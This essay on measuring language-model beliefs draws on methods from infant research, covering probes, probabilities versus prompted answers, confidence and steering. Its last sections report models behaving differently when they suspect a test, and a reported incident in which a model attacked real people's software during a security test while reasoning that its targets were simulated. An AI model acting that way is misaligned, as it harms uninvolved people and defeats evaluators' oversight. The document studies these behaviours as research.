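A model's answer and a probe's reading can indicate different beliefs, and researchers have to decide which to trust, if either. Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem in studying what infants believe about hidden objects. Infants as young as 2.5 months look longer when one object seems to pass through the place where another is hidden. But they do not reach for an object in the dark until several months later, or pull away a cover to get a hidden object until about 8 to 10 months.

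### Looking without reaching

One explanation is that young infants know the object is there but cannot plan how to get it. To get a toy hidden under a cloth, a baby has to move the cloth first. In 1997, Munakata and colleagues proposed instead that an infant's representation of a hidden object varies in strength and grows stronger with experience, and that some tasks need a stronger representation than others.

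Suppose an infant's representation of a hidden object needs a strength of 2 to lengthen looking, 5 to start a reach in the dark and 8 to make the infant pull off a cover. An infant whose representation has a strength of 4 will look longer at an impossible event but will never search for the object. A psychologist would conclude from the looking test that this infant knows the object still exists, and from either search test that the infant doesn't know this.

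If experience strengthens a representation, infants should search more for a hidden object they know well than for a new one. Shinskey and Munakata (2005) tested this in *Familiarity Breeds Searching* with 24 infants aged 7 months. They offered each infant the same clay object repeatedly, for 14 trials on average, usually until the infant stopped reaching for it. They then offered the familiar object on some trials and new ones on others, either in the light or just before turning the lights off. Parents held the infants' hands until a second after the lights went out, so that no infant could finish a reach planned in the light.

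In the light, the infants reached for new objects on 88% of trials and for the familiar one on 39%. In the dark, they preferred the familiar object, reaching for it on 32% of trials and for new ones on 20%.

Difficulty with planning cannot explain the reversal, because both objects required the same reach and neither had a cover. Incomplete habituation, the usual explanation for a familiarity preference, does not explain it either, since the same infants clearly preferred new objects when they could see them. But new objects might be harder to remember, so an infant could understand that hidden objects persist and still lose track of an unfamiliar one. The experiment also measured only reaching. It is good evidence that familiarity with an object helps infants search for it, but it does not show that weak representations cause the whole gap between looking and searching.

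### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Language models have a similar gap. A researcher can check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words and ask the model which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods in six models, including two versions of GPT-3.5. Direct probabilities were nearly always at least as accurate as prompted answers. The two methods agreed less when the question was less like plain word prediction.

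Hu and Levy suggested describing the gap as one between competence and performance. Linguists use these words to separate what speakers know about their language from what they do with it on a given occasion. For example, a tired person who says "the keys to the cabinet is" still knows English grammar. On this view, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences would reflect its competence, and its answers to questions would reflect its performance.

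Roni Katzir argued that the distinction between competence and performance does not suit models. In Katzir's view, people can correct a slip given more time, but a model's probabilities follow mechanically from its parameters and the preceding text, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy pointed out that models can also correct errors if the prompt includes examples or the models reason before answering.

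Later results make it harder to equate probabilities with competence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both by comparing the probabilities each model assigned and by asking the model directly. Both methods were accurate, and models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked. But the methods' agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If each method were right on 80% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 68% of pairs. With a score of 0.25, they would agree on only 76%.

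If a model's answers to such questions were based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. Song and colleagues found no sign of this, even when the two models differed only in the random seed used for training. Prompting a model and measuring its probabilities may therefore draw on partly different information, in which case a prompted answer is not just a noisy report of the probabilities.

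Asking a model directly can even be a better measure than comparing the probabilities it assigns. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, the natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". All the models gave the natural reply the higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse than on this measure when asked to choose between the sentences, but Gemma 4 31B chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time, much more often than it gave the right sentence the higher probability.

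Pasternak suspected that models seldom add capitals or bold type without a reason in the preceding text. Such emphasis would distort the probability of any sentence that contains it, but would matter less when a model only has to judge the sentence. To test this, Pasternak marked emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model should be even less likely to write. As predicted, accuracy generally fell more when measured by probabilities than by prompted choices. The choices were significantly more accurate in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. Probabilities can therefore also understate what a model has learned. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing a sentence and prompted choices to understanding one. On that view, neither is the only true measure of competence.

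### When failures count

As in the dispute over VoE tests, defenders of a claim can also use the distinction between competence and performance to protect it from all evidence, by blaming every failure on the task. Shinskey and Munakata raise this problem for theories that infants start out with abstract principles about objects. With each additional factor that defenders use to excuse a failure, such as poor memory or poor problem-solving, the principles explain less.

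The explanation that a task's extra demands caused a failure is more convincing when it predicts which subjects will fail. Such demands tend to hurt younger children most, and Hu and Frank (2024) predicted in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that they would also hurt smaller and less trained models most. They tested 13 models on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each. In one test of reasoning, the more demanding method required a model to write the next numbers in a pattern, while the less demanding one only required it to give the right numbers a higher probability than the listed alternatives. For three of the four abilities, the advantage of the less demanding method shrank reliably as models got larger. It also shrank over the training of one model, for both abilities that Hu and Frank tracked.

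The exception was a set of trick questions. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. On these questions, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred strange answers to both. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The small models had probably not learned enough to favor the tempting answer, so their slight preference for the right one does not show that they could solve the problem but failed to express the solution. When a model passes an easier test and fails a harder one, the harder test may be hiding an ability, or the model may have passed the easier test without that ability.

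### Right activations and wrong answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. The probes worked best on the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer reply about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model answering trivia questions, probing those words instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The probes could also distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, sometimes even when the model usually answered it incorrectly. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

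Such a model resembles an infant who looks longer at an impossible event but does not search. Its activations might contain weak evidence for the right answer that is outweighed by other influences on the output. But the researchers trained the probes on answers they had marked as right or wrong, so the probes may have learned to combine clues that the model never combines. The probes also worked on new tasks only when those tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, which is evidence against a single internal record of which answers are true.

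### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Two measures called "confidence" can predict different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence. Later, without warning, the models had to decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran also calculated a second kind of confidence from the probability of the chosen answer.

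Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. There was no reliable difference for confidence calculated from probabilities.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer for which it stated less than 70% confidence, stated confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance).

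Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer. However, a sincere but mistaken belief would produce the same pattern. People who are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so confidently and act on it, so their confidence will predict what they do better than it predicts the truth. The probabilities are the better guide to whether these four models are right, but stated confidence adds information about what the models will do.

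Kumaran found a similar split inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe on the activations just after an answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later withhold that answer, although the model had not yet seen the prompt about withholding answers. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes had almost perpendicular directions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

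### Changing the activations

Researchers can use steering or removal to test whether a model relies on what a probe detects. If h is the list of activations and d is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, they calculate:

steering: h + αd

removal: h − (h · d)d

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removal gives (0, 4). If steering changes the model's answers, the direction can influence them. If removal makes the answers worse, the model was probably relying on something along that direction.

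Kumaran took the average difference between Gemma 4's activations when it stated high and low confidence, and removed the part of this direction that overlapped with a similar direction for the probabilities. Steering toward low confidence along the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld few answers to begin with. With the overlap removed, the direction for the probabilities also changed how often the model withheld answers.

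These results show that the directions can affect the decision, but not that they represent a belief. A direction that made the model more cautious would also make it withhold more answers, whatever the model represented as true. Kumaran steered the model at the end of the prompt that asked for the decision, so the steering may have changed the choice directly and not the model's assessment of its answer. Strong steering can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Removing a direction may change nothing, even if the model normally uses it, because the model can get the same information from another direction.

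A better test would use a belief with specific practical consequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, a change in what it represents as true about umbrellas would explain that choice, while general caution would not.

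### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found.

| Requirement | What it means | How well the truth directions meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the facts | Well, for simple facts: some probes trained on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary |
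| Coherence | Readings follow the rules of logic and stay the same when the wording changes | Partly: probes generalized better after training on statements and their opposites |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects | Partly: some probes worked on new subjects, but statements about cities had different directions with and without "not" |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output | Partly: shifting activations changed the model's true-or-false answers |

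The evidence for use is the least complete, because answering "true" or "false" is a narrow task. A direction that affected only those two words would pass this test, but a belief about umbrellas should also affect advice about rain. The evidence for uniformity also looks weaker now that Poulis and colleagues have found that a short question before a statement can turn the direction.

No single requirement is enough, since a representation of popular opinion could be both coherent and accurate about settled facts.

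Herrmann and Levinstein include the accuracy requirement, even though beliefs can be false, because researchers need a starting point. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language begins by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once a method works on plain facts, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs. This is a sensible way to begin, but success on plain facts does not show that the method will still measure belief on contested questions, where truth and popular opinion are more likely to differ.

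### Belief as a pattern of behavior

On views like Dennett's, a belief is a pattern in what an agent does and needs no internal representation of this kind. Decision theorists likewise infer beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. People also attributed beliefs to one another successfully long before anyone could examine a living brain.

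Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this approach works for people, but argued in 2024 that language models provide too little behavior to interpret, because they could not collect on a bet and did little except produce text. This argument is weaker now that models work as agents on long tasks, where an observer can study many more of the models' choices.

When two measures conflict, a researcher looking for an internal representation will ask which one measures it correctly, and may conclude that the model believes one thing and says another. A researcher can instead look for a pattern in the model's behavior, and ask whether one belief predicts what the model does across many situations. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this second approach, because a single number for each case predicted a capable model's answers to many different questions.

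One number will not always be enough to describe what a model believes. When Tran asked a model the same question again, its stated confidence tended to fall while the probability of its answer rose, so the two measures could not both be estimates of one degree of belief. A defender of the pattern view could dismiss the rise in probability, because a model is more likely to give an answer it has already given. If the measures still disagreed after researchers removed such confounds, the defender should conclude that the model has no definite degree of belief on that question. The same could be true of an infant who looks longer when a hidden toy seems to vanish but never searches for it.

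## Applying infant-style controls to a model, and where the comparison fails

Before concluding that two measures of a belief disagree, a researcher should check whether something other than the belief is affecting one of them. Bogartz and colleagues checked the drawbridge result by crossing what infants had watched before the test with what they saw during it. The same calculation can be applied to a language model.

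### A worked example

This example is invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model believes that the museum in the town of Aldmere is closed on Mondays (claim A) rather than on Tuesdays (claim B). The model first reads a leaflet that states one of the claims. The researcher then measures the surprisal of a test sentence that states A or B, and treats each reading as

surprisal = L ± C ± P

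L is the general level of surprisal. C is the effect of the context, which the researcher adds if the test sentence contradicts the leaflet and subtracts if the sentence repeats the leaflet. P is the effect of conflict with a belief in A, which the researcher adds for sentence B and subtracts for sentence A.

| Leaflet | Test sentence | Sum | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | L − C − P | 4 bits |
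| A | B | L + C + P | 12 bits |
| B | A | L + C − P | 8 bits |
| B | B | L − C + P | 8 bits |

The four readings average 8 bits, so L = 8. The B sentences average 10 bits and the A sentences 6, and this difference is 2P, so P = 2. The sentences that contradict the leaflet also average 10 bits and those that repeat it 6, so C = 2.

Using only the first leaflet, the researcher would have found a gap of 8 bits between the two sentences, with no way to divide it between C and P. Using only the second, the researcher would have found no gap, and the model would have seemed to have no view about the museum.

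With four readings and three unknowns, one check is possible. The two readings after one leaflet should add up to the same total as the two after the other, and here both totals are 16. If the totals differed, one leaflet would be making everything after it more surprising, which the formula does not allow for.

But the formula also assumes that both leaflets have equally large effects, which the check does not test. Suppose the model has no belief about the museum, the first leaflet moves each reading by 4 bits, and the second has no effect. The readings would again be 4, 12, 8 and 8. The researcher can tell these cases apart by measuring the surprisal of both sentences with no leaflet. If P is 2, sentence B will have 4 bits more surprisal than sentence A. If the leaflets caused the whole pattern, the two sentences will have equal surprisal.

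Testing a model without any earlier text is like testing infants without habituation trials, and it may be the better first test for a model. The crossed design is most useful when the researcher cannot avoid earlier text, for example when studying what a model believes halfway through a long conversation.

C could reflect either copying the word "Tuesdays" or accepting the leaflet as evidence. A leaflet that says the library is closed on Tuesdays would help separate the two, since it includes the word but doesn't mention the museum.

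### What the belief term still contains

P includes every other difference between the two sentences. Many museums are closed on Mondays, so a model that had never been trained on text about Aldmere would probably still assign lower surprisal to sentence A. The researcher therefore needs a comparison model that lacks the belief but is otherwise as similar as possible. An untrained network would be unsuitable because it would not have learned English.

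*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes one way to get such a model, which it calls controlled rearing. Inspired by comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, researchers train models on text constructed to test a particular hypothesis. Here they could train two models on the same text, but leave out all documents about the Aldmere museum for one of them.

If the comparison model gives P = 1.5, subtracting that leaves 0.5. The gap between the sentences is 2P, so wording and general knowledge about museums account for 3 of its 4 bits. The remaining bit, a factor of two in probability, comes from what the model learned about this museum.

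A remainder this small could arise by chance. If each estimate of P had a standard error of 0.3, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.42, nearly as large as the remainder. Two models can also differ because their training started from different random settings, so the comparison needs more than one pair of models.

The researcher can instead test many museums, half closed on Mondays and half on Tuesdays. For the Tuesday museums, the wording works against the true claim, so P would be −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. Averaging this with the 2 for the Monday museums gives 0.5 again, without a comparison model. This works only if the bias toward Mondays is about the same for both groups.

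### Infant faults and their counterparts

Most of the faults that troubled infant research have some counterpart in models, though the match is closer for some than for others.

| Fault in infant studies | Counterpart in a model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete habituation | Earlier text still affects the reading | Delete the text, or cross the contexts |
| Unknown sign of preference | Unclear whether the reading rises or falls when an expectation fails | Calibrate on known cases and fix the direction in advance |
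| Perceptual novelty | Rare words or an unfamiliar format | Make an irrelevant change of similar size |
| Small samples | Few sentences, wordings or models | Use dozens of sentences and several unrelated models |
| Flexible analysis | Free choice of layer, token, score or context length | Choose on one set of sentences and test on another |

The first row is the loosest match. Models do not get bored, and the earlier text remains available to the model unless the researcher removes it, so the researcher does not have to guess how much the model has "taken in" before starting the test.

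The sign of the context effect is also clearer than it was in the drawbridge dispute, at least for surprisal, because repetition made words more probable in all five models that Niu and colleagues tested. But the sign is a problem for probes. Contrast-consistent search, for example, finds a direction but does not determine which end of it means "true".

Small samples are easy to overlook in models because readings take so little effort to collect. Suppose the belief adds 0.5 to P on average, but its effect varies between museums with a standard deviation of 2. With 16 museums, the standard error is 0.5, so the effect could easily be due to chance. With 64, it is 0.25. Rerunning the same 16 sentences would not help, because the surprisals would be the same.

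Flexible analysis may be a bigger problem in research on models than in research on infants. A researcher with 40 layers, two token positions and two kinds of probe has 160 possible analyses. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would be significant by chance if the model represented nothing relevant. Control tasks help when the researcher applies the same search to the control labels. It also helps to run every reasonable analysis and compare the results with those from shuffled labels, as Michel and colleagues did with infants' pupil data.

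### Where a model is the easier subject

The order of events complicated the drawbridge dispute throughout, because seeing one test event changes an infant before the next. With a model, a researcher can avoid this problem by giving each of the four museum conditions to an identical copy, so that every condition comes first. The copies also match each other more closely than a control group of infants can match a test group.

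Researchers can also equalize two models' experience before comparing them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention fixing the training data or training models further on the test task. Although they criticize using human tests on models, they regard this kind of control as an advantage over psychology.

The greatest advantage of studying a model is that researchers can alter it internally. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the activations that seems to encode the museum's closing day. If the model relies on that direction, removing it should lower P from 2 toward the comparison model's 1.5 and leave C at 2. If C also fell, the removal would have damaged something more general, such as the model's ability to use earlier text.

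These advantages are smaller for a model that researchers can reach only through a company's website. The company may change the model or its hidden instructions without notice, and it may not release the probabilities or activations.

### Frank's ground rules

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank made an early case for borrowing from infant research. He argued that developmental methods, alongside the usual computational ones, can help researchers find out which abstractions support a model's behaviour. He compared the problem to meeting an alien intelligence and asking whether it has our concepts, and pointed out that psychologists have long asked the same question about children.

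In a thread that April, Frank (2023) set out ground rules for claiming that a model has some mental ability. The prompt is the task, and one generated answer is like one measurement of one person. A claim therefore needs at least dozens of test items and dozens of answers, along with several ways of framing the task. In the replies, Frank added that the items should be absent from the training data. Frank mocked judgments based on a single screenshot by imagining a researcher who gives one passer-by a computer science problem and then announces what "people" can compute.

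Frank also wanted researchers to argue explicitly that a task measures the ability in question, which means defending the linking hypothesis. Every study needs a control that differs only in whether it requires that ability. For false beliefs, one such control is a false photograph. In the story about David's wine, somebody could photograph the garage before Marta moves the bottle, and researchers could ask the model where the wine is in the picture. Answering requires tracking an outdated record, but not anyone's beliefs. A model that did equally well on both versions might have no specific ability to track beliefs.

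Frank proposed treating the chatbots of 2023 as "non-human subjects" because researchers could not reproduce their answers. This part of the reasoning does not apply to surprisals from a downloaded model, which researchers can reproduce exactly. They need repeated runs only for answers that the model generates at random. The advice to use many items is still just as important.

### For and against borrowing the methods

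Researchers who favor borrowing methods from infant studies to test models mostly want to adopt the habit of testing rival explanations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this habit in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 NeurIPS keynote. Her example is the finding that infants prefer a helper to a hinderer. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber in the original display bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. They varied which episodes included the bounce, and infants preferred the character from the episode that had it. When the climber bounced in both, the infants split evenly. Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's displays might have hidden the climber's goal, and the large replication came later.

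Mitchell regards this kind of exchange as common in psychology and rare in AI research, where reviewers tend to call a repeated study incremental. But psychologists took 17 years to reach the large replication, and a model tested today may be out of use long before anyone replies, so borrowed controls will be more useful if researchers build them into the first study.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, add that a badly chosen test can also hide an ability. Dogs seemed to lack object permanence because they failed a task in which a person moved a treat inside a container. Later work suggested that the container had distracted them, and dogs passed other tests. Language models have made errors in sums with long numbers partly because they process common groups of digits as single tokens. They did much better when researchers reduced this problem.

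Some researchers borrow whole procedures. *CheeseBench* (2026) turns published rodent experiments into tasks for language models, which get no task-specific instructions and must learn from a numerical reward. This removes some of the help that a wordy prompt might give, but it also encourages comparing a model's score with a rat's, the kind of comparison the critics object to.

Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if it displayed zero nobody would conclude that the robot had died. They express the problem with a standard equation for a test score:

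X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the hidden trait, λ is how strongly the score responds to it, α is a constant and ε is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if the equation holds in the same way for both, a condition called measurement invariance. Psychologists test for this condition in people, but few researchers have tested for it before giving a human test to a model.

In one of their examples, a model gets a human-looking score on a personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every item. Answers run from 1 to 5, and some items are reversed, so that an answer of 4 counts as 2. If half the items are reversed, a model that always answers 4 will average 3. That is within the range of average trait scores in one large sample of people, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66.

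This is a strong argument against inferring human traits from a model's scores, but a weaker one against borrowing controls from infant research. A control for repetition assumes only that repetition can affect the measurement, not that a model and an infant share a trait. Researchers can test for this effect in each model separately.

The equation implies that P alone can't show which of two models believes a claim more strongly. Suppose two models believe claim A equally strongly, but λ, which measures how strongly surprisal responds to belief, is four times as large in one as in the other. Their values of P, after correction for wording, might be 2 and 0.5. A researcher who ranked the models by P would be ranking them by λ. Sühr and colleagues doubt that measurement invariance holds even between language models, since developers train them on different data.

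Nobody has settled whether a model is an individual or a population. A model can play many characters, so there is some case for treating it as either. The choice affects the sample size, because a thousand answers from one model could count as data from one subject or from a thousand. Counting each model as one subject is not a simple solution, because many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard were variants of a few originals.

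### What a model has already read

Unlike infants, a language model may well have been trained on the drawbridge study, the objections to it and the expected results.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It adapts a classic reasoning test in which people infer a new relationship from known ones, and uses invented names because the original facts may be in a model's training data. Invented names prevent a model from recalling an answer, but it can still recognise the kind of test, such as a false-belief story in which David has become Teodor and the wine has become a violin. Researchers also have to change the structure so that the familiar answer is wrong, as in the version where David watches through the window.

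A model may also receive a different stimulus from the one the researcher intends. Mitchell's group tested people and three reasoning models on puzzles about coloured grids, giving the models the colours as numbers (8 for light blue). When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a model used the numerical values of the colour codes, which people looking at the grid could not see. An infant may also attend to the wrong feature of a display, but the psychologist can see that feature.

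### When a model suspects a test

Current models often recognise that they are being tested, whereas infants may find a laboratory strange but do not work out that a psychologist is testing a hypothesis about them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. A highly aware model could still give sound results if it were also invariant.

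In the museum example, a leaflet that says "Tuesdays" may look like part of a test to a model that believes the museum is closed on Mondays. If the model then expects another false statement, the surprisal of sentence A after that leaflet might rise from 8 to 9 bits and that of sentence B fall from 8 to 7. P would drop from 2 to 1.5, the same as in the comparison model, which has no belief for the leaflet to contradict. The researcher would conclude that the model had no belief either, although its belief had made it suspect a test. The check on the totals would not reveal this, because both totals would still be 16.

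Violation-of-expectation tests are especially exposed to this problem, since they depend on showing the subject something that ought not to happen.

Researchers can estimate the effect by changing only what they tell the model about its situation. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a tempting shortcut. With one added line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time, down from 34% without it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

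peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believed it was in a test. Another line of the same length, saying perhaps that a customer would review the work, would help to separate a response to testing from a response to being watched.

Measuring a model's suspicion that it is being tested raises the same difficulties as measuring any other belief, even when the measurement is meant to be direct. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the evidence. The judge found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour,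 or in which direction. The 43% is also an indirect measure and needs controls, such as transcripts of real work that look like tests.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. During a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

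The model's written reasoning and its direct answers therefore pointed to different beliefs. A researcher who saw only the reasoning might have excused the attack as an honest mistake about what was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as a check. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

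### When training changes the measure

Developers can train a model on the same measure that researchers use to study it. This sometimes happens by accident, as when a Google training run put pressure on the model's written reasoning. In infant research, by contrast, nobody rewards babies for looking longer at impossible events, and one laboratory's findings do not change how later babies respond.

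The same could happen to surprisal. Suppose the Aldmere museum changes its closing day to Tuesday, and developers train the model on sentences about the museum until P falls below the comparison model's 1.5. The model may have learned the new closing day, or it may have learned only which word to expect in sentences like these. P can no longer distinguish the two, because the developers trained the model to lower P. A measure not used in the training could still distinguish them, such as whether the model now includes the museum when a visitor asks for a Monday itinerary.
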